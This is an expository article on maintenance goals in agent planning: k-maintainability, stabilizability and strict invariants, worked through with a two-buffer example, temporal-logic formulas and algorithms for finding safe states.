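# Keeping a condition true when outside events can break it: k-maintainability and strict invariants

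## Agents, outside events and goals of keeping something true

A maintenance goal is a goal to keep a condition true over time, rather than to make it true once. The difference matters wherever the world can change without the agent acting. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a robot or a person. An agent that has to empty an inbox is finished when the last message is gone, but one that has to keep the inbox empty is never finished, because a new message may arrive at any time.

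An exogenous event, or outside event, is a change that the agent does not cause and cannot prevent. Such events make it hard to say what an agent must do to meet a maintenance goal. Nobody can keep an inbox empty at every instant while customers are free to write to it, so if the condition must never fail, the fastest agent would do no better than an idle one. *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues, 2008) proposes judging the agent by recovery. An agent k-maintains a condition if, from every state it can get into, it restores the condition within k steps once outside events pause.

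### Achieving and maintaining

The inbox in their article belongs to a customer service department. Customers add requests, and the agent processes and removes them. Suppose the agent clears requests whenever it can, but they arrive faster than it can handle them, so the inbox never becomes empty. Baral and colleagues want to say that this agent still maintains the empty inbox, because it would empty the inbox if requests slowed down enough. They are judging the agent's behavior, which doesn't change how long the customers wait.

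*A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies* (Baral and Eiter, 2004) gives a second example, in which a cleaner must keep a room clean but may not work while people are using it. People use the room without a break, so it stays dirty through no fault of the cleaner. The room's owner can reasonably ask for a conditional guarantee that if people leave the cleaner alone in the room for k steps, the room will be clean at the end of them.

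With a mobile robot, the interference may be deliberate. The robot has to keep the space in front of it free of obstacles while an adversary keeps putting new ones there, and nothing the robot does can clear the space permanently. In this case, unlike the others, Baral and colleagues prefer that the robot take a path with no adversary on it. They accept recovery between the adversary's interventions only where no such path exists.

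*Maintainability* (Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland, 2000) gives the most detailed account of a fourth case, which concerns databases. A company keeps one table of employees and one of departments. Every employee's department must appear in the department table, and every department's manager must appear in the employee table as a member of that department. If a user deletes an employee who manages a department, the second requirement no longer holds. A trigger (a rule that the database software runs automatically after a change) then deletes the department and the records of everyone in it, which makes the tables consistent again. If users sent deletions in an unbroken stream, and each took effect at once, the tables might never become consistent, however good the triggers. In practice this does not happen, because database systems block outside updates until the triggers have finished. Database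 designers can therefore guarantee the pause that the triggers need, whereas nobody can guarantee one for the cleaner.

An observer who sees only the contents of an inbox cannot distinguish a diligent agent flooded with requests from an agent that never opens a message, because the inbox stays full in both cases. The observer also needs to know who caused each change and what the agent would have done if requests had stopped for a while. For this reason, Baral and colleagues based their definition on a model that separates the agent's actions from exogenous events.

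### Origins of the work

The model predates k-maintainability and comes from the theory of discrete event systems, whose state jumps from one value to another when an event occurs, as in a production line or a communications network. Nakamura and colleagues adapted their definitions from Özveren, Willsky and Antsaklis (1991), *Stability and stabilizability of discrete event dynamic systems*. There, a system is stable with respect to a set E of good states if every possible run passes through E again and again. Özveren and Willsky (1989), in *Output Stabilizability of Discrete Event Dynamic Systems*, remarked that their notions of stability might more correctly be thought of as "resiliency or error-recovery", which was also the aim of Nakamura and colleagues.

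The controller in the older theory enables and disables events and may leave the system several ways to continue, whereas the agent in the maintenance work picks one action in each state. The maintenance work also makes the return to E conditional. A stable system returns to E whatever happens, but an agent that k-maintains a condition is required to return only if it gets k steps without disturbance.

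Nakamura and colleagues presented the idea and a simple method for finding a suitable rule of behaviour at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2000. Any rule the method found was correct, but it could fail to find one that existed. Baral and Eiter fixed this in a paper at the ICAPS planning conference in 2004. The 2008 article, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, combines the two papers and adds examples, results and proofs. Its first footnote lists the AAAI paper as *A formal characterization of maintenance goals*, which is not the paper's actual title.

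Baral and Eiter also acknowledged an earlier idea from outside both fields. In 1974 Edsger Dijkstra described networks of machines that return to a legitimate state from any state, and called them self-stabilizing. By 2008 Baral and Eiter regarded k-maintainability and self-stabilization as essentially the same, if one looks at the state of the whole network, and named automatic construction as their main contribution. The 2008 algorithm computes self-stabilizing rules from a description of the system, whereas people had previously invented such rules by hand and then proved them correct.

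### States, actions and events

Baral and colleagues define a system as a quadruple (X, A, Φ, poss):

- X is a finite set of states. (The 2008 article has a script S for it.)
- A is a finite set of actions, made up of the agent's actions and the exogenous events.
- Φ is the transition function: Φ(s, a) is the set of states that can result when action a occurs in state s.
- poss gives, for each state, the actions that are possible there. A possible action always leads to at least one state.

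A further function, exo, gives the exogenous events that may occur in each state s, all of which belong to poss(s). Finally, S is the set of states in which the system may start, and E is the set of states in which the protected condition holds.

Since X is finite, an inbox in this model must have a capacity. Since Φ(s, a) is a set, transitions can be non-deterministic, meaning that an action may have more than one possible outcome. For example, a robot that pushes an obstacle may or may not move it. The model assigns no probabilities to the outcomes, so any guarantee about an agent must hold for all of them. The function exo needs the most care when building the model, because an event left out of it cannot happen in the model, and guarantees proved there do not cover that event if it happens in the world.

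Baral and colleagues call a run of the system a trajectory. It is a sequence s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂ and so on, alternating states and actions. Each action must be possible in the state before it, and each new state must be one of the outcomes that Φ allows. They assume that points in time are so close together that only one change can occur at each. If a customer's message arrives while the agent is deleting another, the model places the arrival either before or after the deletion.

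Any number of exogenous events may occur between two actions of the agent, and the agent may also take several actions in a row. Some earlier planning methods, including one that Barbeau, Kabanza and St-Denis published in 1995, required the agent and its environment to take turns. Baral and colleagues dropped this requirement because nothing in the real world enforces turns. The k in k-maintainability is a number of steps, where a step is one change of state, however long it takes.

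### The two-buffer system

The main example has two buffers, each of which holds up to three objects. Objects arrive in buffer 1 without any action by the agent. The agent moves them to buffer 2 and processes them there, and each object leaves buffer 2 as soon as the agent has processed it. Baral and colleagues adapted the example from a 1998 book by Passino and Burgess on the stability of discrete event systems. They had in mind agents that keep an upload area clear by moving submitted files to other directories, and robots that carry things from one place to another.

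A state is a pair (i, j), with i objects in buffer 1 and j in buffer 2. Both numbers run from 0 to 3, which gives 16 states. The agent performs three of the four actions.

| Action | Whose | Possible when | Result from (i, j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M12: move an object from buffer 1 to buffer 2 | agent | i ≥ 1 and j ≤ 2 | (i − 1, j + 1) |
| M21: move an object from buffer 2 to buffer 1 | agent | i ≤ 2 and j ≥ 1 | (i + 1, j − 1) |
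| Proc: process an object in buffer 2 | agent | j ≥ 1 | (i, j − 1) |
| Ins: insert an object into buffer 1 | exogenous | i ≤ 2 | (i + 1, j) |

Every action here has exactly one result, so the system is deterministic. Baral and colleagues write that the sums are "modulo 3", which must be a mistake. Under that rule, a third insertion would turn (2, 0) into (0, 0) and empty the buffer, but in their diagram it leads to (3, 0).

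The goal is to keep buffer 1 empty, so E consists of the four states (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), and the number of objects in buffer 2 does not matter. The system starts with both buffers empty, so S contains only (0, 0). A single insertion breaks the condition, and the agent has no action that prevents one. It can only empty buffer 1 afterwards. Because insertions and the agent's actions need not alternate, two more objects may arrive and fill buffer 1 before the agent first acts.

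### Control and closure

A control, which other authors call a policy, is a function K from states to the agent's actions, where K(s) must be possible in s. K may be undefined in some states, and there the agent does nothing. K depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no memory of how it got there, but it must know the current state exactly. Ozveren and Willsky studied the harder case in which a controller observes only some of the events and has to infer the state from them. Baral and colleagues do not address that case.

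For the buffers they propose a control K_b with two rules:

- If buffer 1 holds an object and buffer 2 has room, move an object across (M12).
- If buffer 1 is empty and buffer 2 is not, or if buffer 2 is full, process an object (Proc).

The control is undefined in (0, 0) because there is nothing to do. K_b never uses M21, which can only work against this goal. The agent keeps processing even when buffer 1 is empty and the goal already holds, which makes room in buffer 2 for the next arrivals.

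Once the control is fixed, the next change in any state s is either K(s) or one of the events in exo(s). The closure of S is the set of states that the system can reach from S through these changes. We can compute it by starting with S and repeatedly adding every state that one change can produce from a state already in the set, until no new states appear. This procedure ends because there are finitely many states.

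For the buffers under K_b, the closure of (0, 0) contains all 16 states. Three insertions in a row lead to (3, 0). If the agent's moves and the insertions then alternate, the system passes through (2, 1), (3, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 3) to (3, 3), where both buffers are full even though the agent has followed its rules throughout.

Baral and colleagues use the closure because an exogenous event that strikes in one of its states always leads to another state in it. If the agent can recover from every state in the closure and an event interrupts a recovery, the agent can start again from a state that the guarantee also covers. The agent also needs rules only for the states in the closure, which limits the work. The paper cites Matthew Ginsberg's 1989 warning that covering every conceivable state can require exponentially many rules.

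The size of the closure depends on the control as well as on the events. Suppose the agent moves an object from buffer 1 to buffer 2 only when buffer 2 is empty, and otherwise processes what is there. Buffer 2 then never holds more than one object, and the closure shrinks to eight states, though the agent takes longer to clear a full buffer 1. If the agent never acts, the closure has only four states, (0, 0) to (3, 0), and buffer 1 is never empty after the first insertion.

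## Choosing what "keep it true" should mean

An instruction to keep buffer 1 empty may mean that the buffer must never hold an object, that it must become empty again and again, or that the agent must empty it whenever it gets the chance. Let f stand for the condition "buffer 1 is empty", which holds in exactly the states of E. Temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about change over time, has short formulas for the first two meanings, *always f* and *always eventually f*. It has no such ready-made formula for the third, which Baral and colleagues call k-maintainability.

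The words "maintain" and "maintenance" alone don't show which demand an author means. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011), on planning when actions have uncertain outcomes, uses "maintainability goal" for always q, the strictest of the three. Baral and colleagues report that Charles Ortiz's maintenance actions also keep a formula true throughout. Wooldridge and Dunne's "maintenance tasks" require the agent to stay out of a set of bad states.

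### Always, and always eventually

*Always f* holds for a trajectory if f holds in every state. In the two-buffer system, *always f* fails at the first change under any control, because the only possible change in (0, 0) is an insertion.

*Always eventually f* holds if, from every point of the trajectory, f holds then or at some later point. Since this applies to every point, f must hold infinitely often, but the gaps between its occurrences may be of any length. Stabilizability makes a property of the system out of this property of a trajectory. Baral and colleagues call S stabilizable with respect to E if there is a control K that meets two conditions:

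- Every trajectory that starts in S, and in which only K and exogenous events act, visits E infinitely often.
- No such trajectory comes to a state in which nothing more can happen. They call this aliveness.

The aliveness condition is needed because the first condition applies only to trajectories, which are infinite by definition. A run that stalls with an object in buffer 1 is not a trajectory, so the first condition would not rule it out.

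The buffers are not stabilizable. To show why, Baral and colleagues give a trajectory that can occur under K_b, the control that moves objects across when there is room and otherwise processes them. An asterisk here marks each state that an insertion produced:

(0, 0), (1, 0)\*, (2, 0)\*, (1, 1), (2, 1)\*, (1, 2), (2, 2)\*, (1, 3), (1, 2), (2, 2)\*, …

From (1, 2) onwards, an insertion, a move to buffer 2 and a processing step repeat forever, so buffer 1 always holds one or two objects. The agent keeps up with the insertions, acting twice for each one and processing objects as fast as they arrive. It fails to empty buffer 1 because every insertion in the cycle comes at (1, 2), when only one more move is needed.

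Other controls fail in the same way. Suppose an object arrives whenever buffer 1 holds exactly one object. The agent can remove only one object at a time, so the number in buffer 1 alternates between two and one and never reaches zero. If the agent stops acting, buffer 1 fills up and the system stalls, which violates aliveness.

The system is stabilizable for a weaker goal that allows up to two objects in buffer 1, because insertions are impossible while the buffer is full. In any state (3, j) the next change must therefore be the agent's, and K_b reduces the number of objects to two within two actions. Baral and colleagues get this unconditional guarantee from the buffer's capacity, which limits insertions without any effort by the agent.

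### The definition of k-maintainability

The definition starts from what the agent would do if nobody disturbed it. For a state s, Baral and colleagues define the k-step unfolding of the control K as the set of all sequences of states s₀, s₁, …, s_l such that:

- s₀ is s, and l is at most k.
- Each later state is a possible result of K's action in the state before it.
- If the sequence has fewer than k steps, K is undefined in its last state.

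An unfolding lists the ways the next k steps can go when only the agent acts. It contains several sequences if an action along the way has several possible outcomes. The buffer system is deterministic, so each of its unfoldings contains a single sequence. The three-step unfolding of K_b from (2, 2) is (2, 2), (1, 3), (1, 2), (0, 3). From (0, 1) it is only (0, 1), (0, 0), because K_b has no action in (0, 0).

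A control K k-maintains S with respect to E if every sequence in the k-step unfolding of K from any state in the closure contains at least one state in E. S is k-maintainable if some control does this, and maintainable if it is k-maintainable for some number k. With k = 0, each sequence consists only of its starting state, so every state in the closure must lie in E, which makes the condition a strict invariant.

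The definition covers every outcome of the agent's actions but requires only a visit to E, so the system may have left E by the end of the k steps. It doesn't include aliveness and doesn't need to, because if the control runs out of actions in a state outside E, the unfolding from that state contains only that state, and the control fails.

For the buffers, the worst state in the closure under K_b is (3, 3). All three objects in buffer 1 have to move to buffer 2, and each move needs a free place there, so the agent alternates processing and moving for six steps: (3, 3), (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2), (1, 3), (1, 2), (0, 3). In general, K_b needs i moves from (i, j), plus i + j − 3 processing steps if that number is positive. K_b therefore 6-maintains the empty buffer, and Baral and colleagues give the same figure.

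The insertion cycle does not conflict with this, because the agent never gets more than two undisturbed steps in a row and the guarantee requires six. The table compares the cycle with a trajectory of isolated insertions and with one in which the agent never acts and buffer 1 fills up.

| Trajectory | always f | always eventually f | f within 6 undisturbed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated insertions: (0, 0), (1, 0)\*, (0, 1), (0, 0), and so on | fails | holds | holds |
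| Insertion cycle under K_b | fails | fails | holds |
| Idle agent: (0, 0), (1, 0)\*, (2, 0)\*, (3, 0)\*, then no change | fails | fails | fails |

Only k-maintainability distinguishes the busy agent in the cycle from the idle agent, since "always eventually f" has the same truth value for both. Later work on agents among moving people relies on the same distinction. In *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States*, for example, an agent searches a supermarket for a person who may walk around during the search.

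The definition covers every state in the closure, so a short route to E is not enough. Baral and colleagues show this with a six-state system in which the agent must get from b to h. It can go through f in two steps, or through c and d in three. While the system is in f, an exogenous event may push it into g, a dead end. A control that takes the two-step route therefore does not k-maintain h for any k, because g is in its closure, whereas the control that takes the three-step route 3-maintains h. If they add an exogenous event that leads from c to f, no control works for any k, since the longer route can then also end in g.

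### Marking the states that events produce

Ordinary temporal logic cannot express this definition in general, because its formulas describe states but not what caused them. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the standard rules for linear-time temporal logic, the branch that evaluates a formula on one infinite sequence of states at a time. A basic statement is true of a sequence if it is true in the first state. "Next φ" is true if φ is true of the sequence without its first state. "Always φ" is true if φ is true of every sequence we can get by dropping zero or more states from the front, and "eventually φ" is true if φ is true of at least one of them. These rules do not depend on actions, so two trajectories with the same states make the same formulas true.

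A small system from Nakamura and colleagues shows why this matters. In state s₂ the agent has an action that leads straight into E, but an exogenous event may occur that leaves the system in s₂. If the event keeps occurring, the system stays in s₂ forever through no fault of the agent. Suppose the agent also has an action "wait", which leaves the system in s₂, and its control chooses that instead. The sequence of states is again s₂, s₂, s₂ and so on, so every formula has the same truth value as before, but k-maintainability has to permit the first history and rule out the second.

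This difficulty does not arise in the buffers. Only an insertion increases the total number of objects, so we can tell from the states alone who caused each change. We could therefore write a formula for this system without any marks, by listing the pairs of states that an insertion connects. The formula would stop working if the agent had an action that also added an object.

The general solution is to record in each state what caused it. Baral and colleagues add a statement, *interfered*, which is true in a state if an exogenous event has just produced it and false if the agent's action has. The asterisks above mark the states where *interfered* is true. Every state gets a second copy that differs only in this mark, so the 16 buffer states become 32. An insertion can lead to only 12 of the marked copies, because it never leaves buffer 1 empty.

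The marking takes little computation, but fitting the result to an existing planning method can take more. Baral and colleagues sketch a translation for the turn-taking method of Barbeau, Kabanza and St-Denis, which merges each run of exogenous events with the agent's action before it. For buffers of capacity n, the translation increases the number of arrows between states from on the order of n² to at least on the order of n³.

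### The printed formula and its extra step

Let Step[k](φ) mean that φ holds now or in one of the next k states. Baral and colleagues express k-maintainability with the following formula, which must hold of every trajectory that starts in S and follows the control:

always Step[k](interfered or f)

In words, any k + 1 consecutive states include one that an exogenous event produced or one in which f holds. The formula describes a single trajectory, so the definition must separately state that some control exists and that all of its trajectories satisfy the formula.

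Under the definition, 0-maintainability means that f never fails. But with k = 0 the formula becomes *always (interfered or f)*, which allows f to fail for as long as an exogenous event is the latest thing that happened. The formula therefore holds for the trajectory of isolated insertions in the table, where buffer 1 is empty only part of the time, because f fails only in (1, 0)\*, which is marked as interfered.

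The discrepancy comes from how steps are counted. Baral and colleagues also give a version of their definition for trajectories, which says that if the k actions a_{i+1} to a_{i+k} are all the agent's, then at least one of the k + 1 states s_i to s_{i+k} must lie in E. The mark on s_i records the action a_i, which came before this window opened. The formula includes that mark, so a window that opens in a state just produced by an event satisfies the formula automatically. The first window that the formula constrains opens one step later, which gives the agent one extra step.

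K_b shows the effect at a larger k. Only an insertion can lead to (3, 3), so that state always has a mark. The worst state without a mark is (3, 2), from which K_b needs five steps to recover. The printed formula therefore holds for every trajectory of K_b at k = 5, although the definition requires k = 6. One step makes little difference in a long recovery, but at k = 0 it is the difference between a condition that never fails and one that the agent repairs immediately.

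The remedy is to test *interfered* only from the next state on:

always (f, or within the next k states: interfered or f)

With k = 0 there are no next states to consider, so the formula reduces to *always f*. With K_b and k = 5, the formula fails at (3, 3)\*, because the system can go through the next five states without f holding or a new insertion occurring. With K_b and k = 6, it holds.

A second adjustment concerns agents that do nothing. Trajectories are infinite, so Baral and colleagues add an endless waiting step wherever the system has stopped altogether, then leave that step out of the formula for simplicity. The omission matters because the waiting steps must be unmarked. If they were marked, the idle agent in the table would pass. The agent must also be able to wait wherever its control gives no action, even if exogenous events can still occur there. If a full buffer 1 accepted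 insertions and discarded the surplus, the system would never stop. Without the extra waiting steps, every change under an idle agent would be an insertion, and the corrected formula would hold for any k from 1 upwards. With an unmarked waiting step in every state where the control is undefined, the idle agent fails, and the formula agrees with the definition.

In 2000, Nakamura and colleagues had instead introduced new temporal operators that depend on who caused each change, leaving the states unmarked. Their version of "always" requires the condition to hold in at least one of the next k states whenever the next k actions are all the agent's. The present state does not count, which makes the operator slightly too strict. Suppose an agent moves one object back and forth, so that the state alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each of these states is either in E or one step from it, as their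 definition of 1-maintainability requires, but the operator fails at (0, 1) for k = 1 because buffer 1 holds an object in the next state. With k = 0, the operator can never hold.

### What a finite record can refute

The choice of specification also determines whether anyone can detect a breach. For a fixed k, a breach of the corrected formula is a run of k + 1 consecutive states in which f fails and no state after the first is marked. With k = 2, the insertion cycle contains such a run, (2, 2)\*, (1, 3), (1, 2), which is complete after eight changes. Later events cannot undo the breach. The printed formula does not count this run as a breach because its first state is marked.

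Amjad and colleagues describe a three-valued temporal logic for judging unfinished runs. A formula is true of a finite record if every infinite continuation would make it true, false if every continuation would make it false, and undecided otherwise. *Always eventually f* stays undecided however long the record is. If *f* means that buffer 1 is empty, a buffer that has held an object for a million steps may still become empty infinitely often, and one that has just become empty may fill and never be empty again. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) makes the same point about the property that something happens infinitely often.

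The corrected formula for a fixed k is a safety property, and *always eventually f* is a liveness property. If a run violates a safety property, some finite record of the run can show it, as *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) explains, whereas any finite record can be continued in a way that satisfies a given liveness property. If we drop k and ask only that f return eventually once events pause, no finite record can show a breach. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives a similar example from fault detection, a system in which every error eventually shows itself but no fixed number of steps is enough to reveal it in every run.

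These limits apply to an observer who knows only the record. An observer who also has a model of the system needs to consider only the continuations that the model allows, as Bollig does throughout. If this observer knows that the agent has no action in (3, 0) and that a full buffer rejects insertions, they can conclude from a record ending in (3, 0) that buffer 1 will never be empty again. Even without a model, an observer can refute the formula for a fixed k if the record includes the marks.

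### Why neither guarantee implies the other

The empty buffer is maintainable but not stabilizable. Nakamura and colleagues claimed in their Proposition 0.1 that every stabilizable set of states is maintainable. Their proof takes a state x in the closure and a trajectory from x to E, and treats every change on that trajectory as a control action, although exogenous events may have caused some of the changes. In 2008 Baral and colleagues showed that a system can be stabilizable but not maintainable when every path from a state in S to a state in E includes at least one exogenous event.

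The buffers are an example if we reverse the goal. Suppose buffer 1 feeds a machine and should not be empty, so E is now the 12 states with i ≥ 1. Under K_b the system reaches (0, 0) if nothing arrives for a while. The only possible change there is an insertion, which returns the system to E. Every trajectory therefore visits E infinitely often and none stalls, so the system is stabilizable. But it isn't maintainable for any k, because the agent has no action in (0, 0) and must wait for an insertion.

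The claim from 2000 holds if the stabilizing control also has an action in every state of the closure outside E. If the system could start in such a state and stay outside E forever with only the agent acting, that run would be a trajectory on which the visits to E stop, which stabilizability rules out. So the system must reach E, and it never repeats a state on the way, since a loop outside E could repeat forever. The number of steps is therefore at most the number of states outside E. The proof of 2000 would have worked under this condition if it had followed the undisturbed trajectory from x instead of an arbitrary one.

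Baral and colleagues point out that agents often have, for each exogenous event, an action with the same effect, and that a stabilizable system is then always maintainable. In the example, an agent that could fetch an object itself would no longer depend on deliveries. All four combinations of the two guarantees occur in the buffers:

| Goal for the buffers | Stabilizable | Maintainable |
|---|---|---|
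| Buffer 1 holds at most two objects | yes | yes, with k = 2 |
| Buffer 1 is empty | no | yes, with k = 6 |
| Buffer 1 is not empty | yes | no |
| Buffer 1 is empty and buffer 2 is full | no | no |

The last goal is an example from Baral and colleagues, who note that the agent cannot get from (0, 0) to (0, 3) by its own actions. The goal isn't stabilizable either, because well-timed insertions can keep buffer 1 from ever becoming empty.

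A k-maintaining agent never needs an outside event to occur, but stabilizability can depend on one. The goal of a non-empty buffer is stabilizable only because a delivery is certain in (0, 0), where the model allows nothing else to happen. Modeling a supplier that may stop delivering requires another exogenous event in (0, 0), one that leaves the state unchanged. The system can then stay in (0, 0) forever, so the goal is no longer stabilizable.

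## Testing whether the condition can be held without a break

Before settling for recovery, a designer can check whether the condition could hold at every moment. This stricter requirement is k-maintainability with k = 0. It is easy to test in the model of Baral and colleagues, and the test doesn't involve the agent's actions.

### A test that leaves out the agent

The event closure of S is S itself together with all the states that exogenous events can produce from S if the agent does nothing. Some control holds the condition strictly if and only if the event closure lies inside E.

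If the event closure contains a state outside E, every control fails, because any number of events can occur before the agent's first action and take the system to that state. If the event closure lies inside E, a control that is undefined everywhere holds the condition, because it adds no states to the closure. Baral and colleagues remark on this second case that 0-maintainability means the agent has nothing to do.

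So if a condition fails the test, nothing the agent does can guarantee that it holds without a break. For example, a door must stay shut, but a gust of wind can open it unless someone has bolted it. If the door starts out bolted, the agent only has to leave it alone, but if it starts out unbolted, the gust may come before the agent reaches the bolt, however quickly the agent moves. Prevention has to happen before the system starts, by changing the starting states or removing an event from the world.

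In the two-buffer system, the goal of keeping buffer 1 empty fails the test after one insertion. The goal of keeping at most two objects in buffer 1 fails after three insertions, in state (3, 0), although it is both stabilizable and 2-maintainable. The goal of keeping at most two objects in buffer 2 passes, since insertions only go into buffer 1. An idle agent meets this goal, but K_b breaks it by moving objects from buffer 1 to buffer 2 until buffer 2 is full.

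An agent with other work to do therefore needs a rule about its own actions. Let N be the set of states whose event closure lies inside E. The agent holds the condition strictly if the system starts in N and every possible outcome of every action the agent takes is also in N. For the goal about buffer 2, N contains all 12 states with j ≤ 2, and the only move that leaves N is M12 when buffer 2 already holds two objects. If the agent processes an object in that case and otherwise follows K_b, it keeps the condition true and still empties both buffers when insertions pause.

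### What changes when the agent is sure of a turn

The test is simple because of the timing. In any state, the same events can occur whichever action the agent has chosen, so waiting never adds an outcome, though acting may.

Many other models give the agent a guaranteed turn. In a safety game, two players take turns moving through a set of states, one trying to keep the play inside E and the other trying to force it out. With a guaranteed turn, an action can change which events are possible next. If the agent moves first in the door example, it bolts the door before the wind can blow, and the condition holds forever.

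Supervisory control, which Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, restricts the controller in another way. A supervisor can disable only some of a system's events. It does not take turns with the system, so the events it cannot disable may occur at any moment, and any condition it must hold strictly has to pass the event-only test against them. The supervisor protects the condition by disabling events it controls, much as the agent above declines to fill buffer 2.

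Whether to assume that the agent gets a turn after each event depends on the system being modeled. Database triggers are guaranteed a turn, but the clerk at the inbox is not. Between these cases are systems in which events can come at any time but not too often. For the buffers, suppose the agent gets r actions after each insertion before the next one can occur. We can record this limit in the state with a counter that each insertion sets to r and each agent action lowers by one. Insertions are possible only when the counter is zero.

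Waiting must count as an action, and the control must specify an action whenever the counter is above zero. Otherwise an agent could do nothing without using up its turns, so the counter would stop and no further insertion could occur. An agent that let one object arrive and never moved again would then pass the event-only test. These requirements rule out the control that is undefined everywhere, so the event-only test is no longer enough to decide whether the condition can be held without a break.

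### Removing the states where a breach can be forced

The procedure that settles this starts with all the states in E. On each pass, it removes any state from which, whatever the agent does, some event or outcome can take the system out of E or into a state already removed. It stops when a full pass removes nothing. If all the system's starting states remain, the agent can hold the condition by always choosing an action that keeps the system among the remaining states. If any starting state has been removed, the environment can force a breach from it.

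In this example, the agent gets one action per insertion, and the goal is to have at most two objects in buffer 1. Only the states just before an insertion need to be checked. The table gives the round in which the procedure removes each of these states.

| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| i = 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| i = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The test removes the states with i = 2 first, because the next insertion puts a third object in buffer 1. From (1, 3), an insertion leads to (2, 3). Buffer 2 is full, so the agent's best action is to process an object. This leads to (2, 2), which has already been removed, so the test removes (1, 3) too. The removals reach (0, 0) in round 7. A state's round number is also the most insertions that the agent can face from that state before buffer 1 holds three objects, if the environment inserts at every opportunity.

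No control can keep buffer 1 from filling up if it gets only one action per insertion. The quantity 2i + j counts the actions still needed, since an object in buffer 1 needs two (a move and a processing step) and an object in buffer 2 needs one. An insertion raises the quantity by 2. M12 and Proc each lower it by 1, M21 raises it by 1, and waiting leaves it unchanged. With one action per insertion, the quantity therefore grows by at least 1 in every round. While buffer 1 has room for another object, the quantity is at most 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. After eight rounds it would be at least 8, so buffer 1 is full by the ninth insertion at the latest.

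K_b reaches this limit exactly. Its first eight rounds end in the states (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2), and there is then no room for the ninth object. Larger buffers only postpone the overflow. By the same argument, if each buffer holds n objects, the overflow happens no later than insertion 3n.

With two actions per insertion, the outstanding work no longer has to grow, and buffer 1 never holds more than one object. The procedure removes the states with i = 1 in its first round, because the next insertion would put a second object in buffer 1. It then stops, leaving all four states with buffer 1 empty. After each insertion, the agent moves one object and processes one, or processes first if buffer 2 is full, so buffer 1 is empty again before the next insertion. K_b already does this when started from (0, 0).

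The agent cannot keep buffer 1 empty at all times, however rarely insertions occur, because each insertion makes the condition false. Giving the agent a hundred actions between insertions would only shorten the time during which the condition is false. Limiting the insertion rate helps when the condition leaves some slack for the agent to use up and restore.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, give an efficient version of the procedure for planning problems whose actions have uncertain outcomes. They treat each outcome as chosen by an opponent trying to reach a fail state, and they work backwards from the fail states to find the other unsafe states. A queue holds states known to be unsafe. For each state it takes from the queue, the algorithm marks every action that might lead there, and it adds a state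 to the queue once all of that state's actions are marked. Each unsafe state enters the queue once, so the worst-case running time is proportional to the number of state-action pairs times the largest number of outcomes of any action.

That bound is linear, but Schmalz and Jain find the method unusable in practice when there are very many unsafe states. A depth-first search called TarjanSafe, from earlier work by Jain and others, often needs to search only a small part of the system, but on a family of layered problems with 2d + 2 states it explores 2^d paths before it finishes. Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI, starts from a given policy and changes it as little as possible whenever it discovers an unsafe state. Its worst-case running time is polynomial. In their experiments, iPI roughly matched TarjanSafe on problems that suit TarjanSafe and scaled exponentially better on a problem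 modelled on Flappy Bird, which does not.

### The strict invariant inside a recovery guarantee

When a condition fails these tests, a recovery guarantee is still possible, but it also requires a strict invariant. For a control K and a number k, the recoverable set R consists of the states from which K reaches E within k undisturbed steps, whatever the outcomes of its actions. K k-maintains S with respect to E exactly when the system never leaves R, so the condition may fail as long as K can still restore it within k undisturbed steps.

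If a state in R lies outside E, the agent's next action leads to a state one step nearer to recovery, so the system stays in R. An action taken in a state in E could lead out of R, but we can delete such actions from K without weakening the guarantee, because the condition already holds there. Only an exogenous event can then break this invariant by taking the system out of R.

For K_b with k = 6, R contains all 16 states, so no event can lead out of it. With k = 5, R contains every state except (3, 3), but one insertion at (2, 3) leads there, so K_b does not 5-maintain the empty buffer.

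The event-only test is unsuitable for R because it ignores the agent's own moves. In the six-state system from the previous section, the agent can go from b to h through f, where an event may push it into the dead end g. No event is possible in b, so events alone never take the system out of R, and the test would pass. But the control that defines R moves the system from b to f, which is also in R, and the event can occur there. An idle agent would stay in R, but R would then mean nothing, because an idle agent never recovers. The check must therefore cover the states that the agent passes through while it recovers. The next section covers the construction algorithm, which finds a control and a recoverable set that fit together.

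Choosing between a strict condition and recovery is therefore partly a matter of choosing which set to protect strictly. R usually contains many states that E does not, so events are less likely to lead out of it. But a single event that does lead out of R ends the guarantee, just as a single event leading out of E would if E were the protected set.

### Planning from one safe state to the next

Some researchers in automated planning, which computes sequences of actions that reach a goal, protect a set of this kind while the agent travels. Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, call a state safe if no sequence of events alone can lead from it to a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach even if events help. This is the event-only test with E replaced by the set of all states that are not dead ends.

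Their main example is an underwater vehicle that must collect samples on a grid and return. Ships cross the grid, and a ship that enters the vehicle's cell destroys the vehicle. The vehicle is safe in cells that no ship can enter, but it sometimes has to leave them because some samples are on the far side of a shipping lane. It crosses the lane with a robust plan, a sequence of actions that succeeds whatever events occur during the crossing. In one of their problems, the vehicle needs five steps to cross and the ship needs eight to interfere.

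The planner first looks for a robust plan that reaches the goal. If it finds none, it looks for an ordinary plan with at most one unsafe action in a row, then at most two, and so on. The vehicle carries out as much of this plan as is certain to end in a safe state, checks where the ships are, and continues. When no part of the plan is certain to work, the planner searches for a robust detour to the next safe state, or the vehicle waits.

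Chrpa and colleagues tested this on six problems with ships and six in which an agent crosses platforms that shrink and vanish, running each problem 100 times. The agent reached its goal in every run. An agent that ignored possible events and replanned only when its next action had become impossible succeeded in between 1 and 24 of the 100 runs on each platform problem. A planner that covers every possible combination of events solved one of the 12 problems within half an hour.

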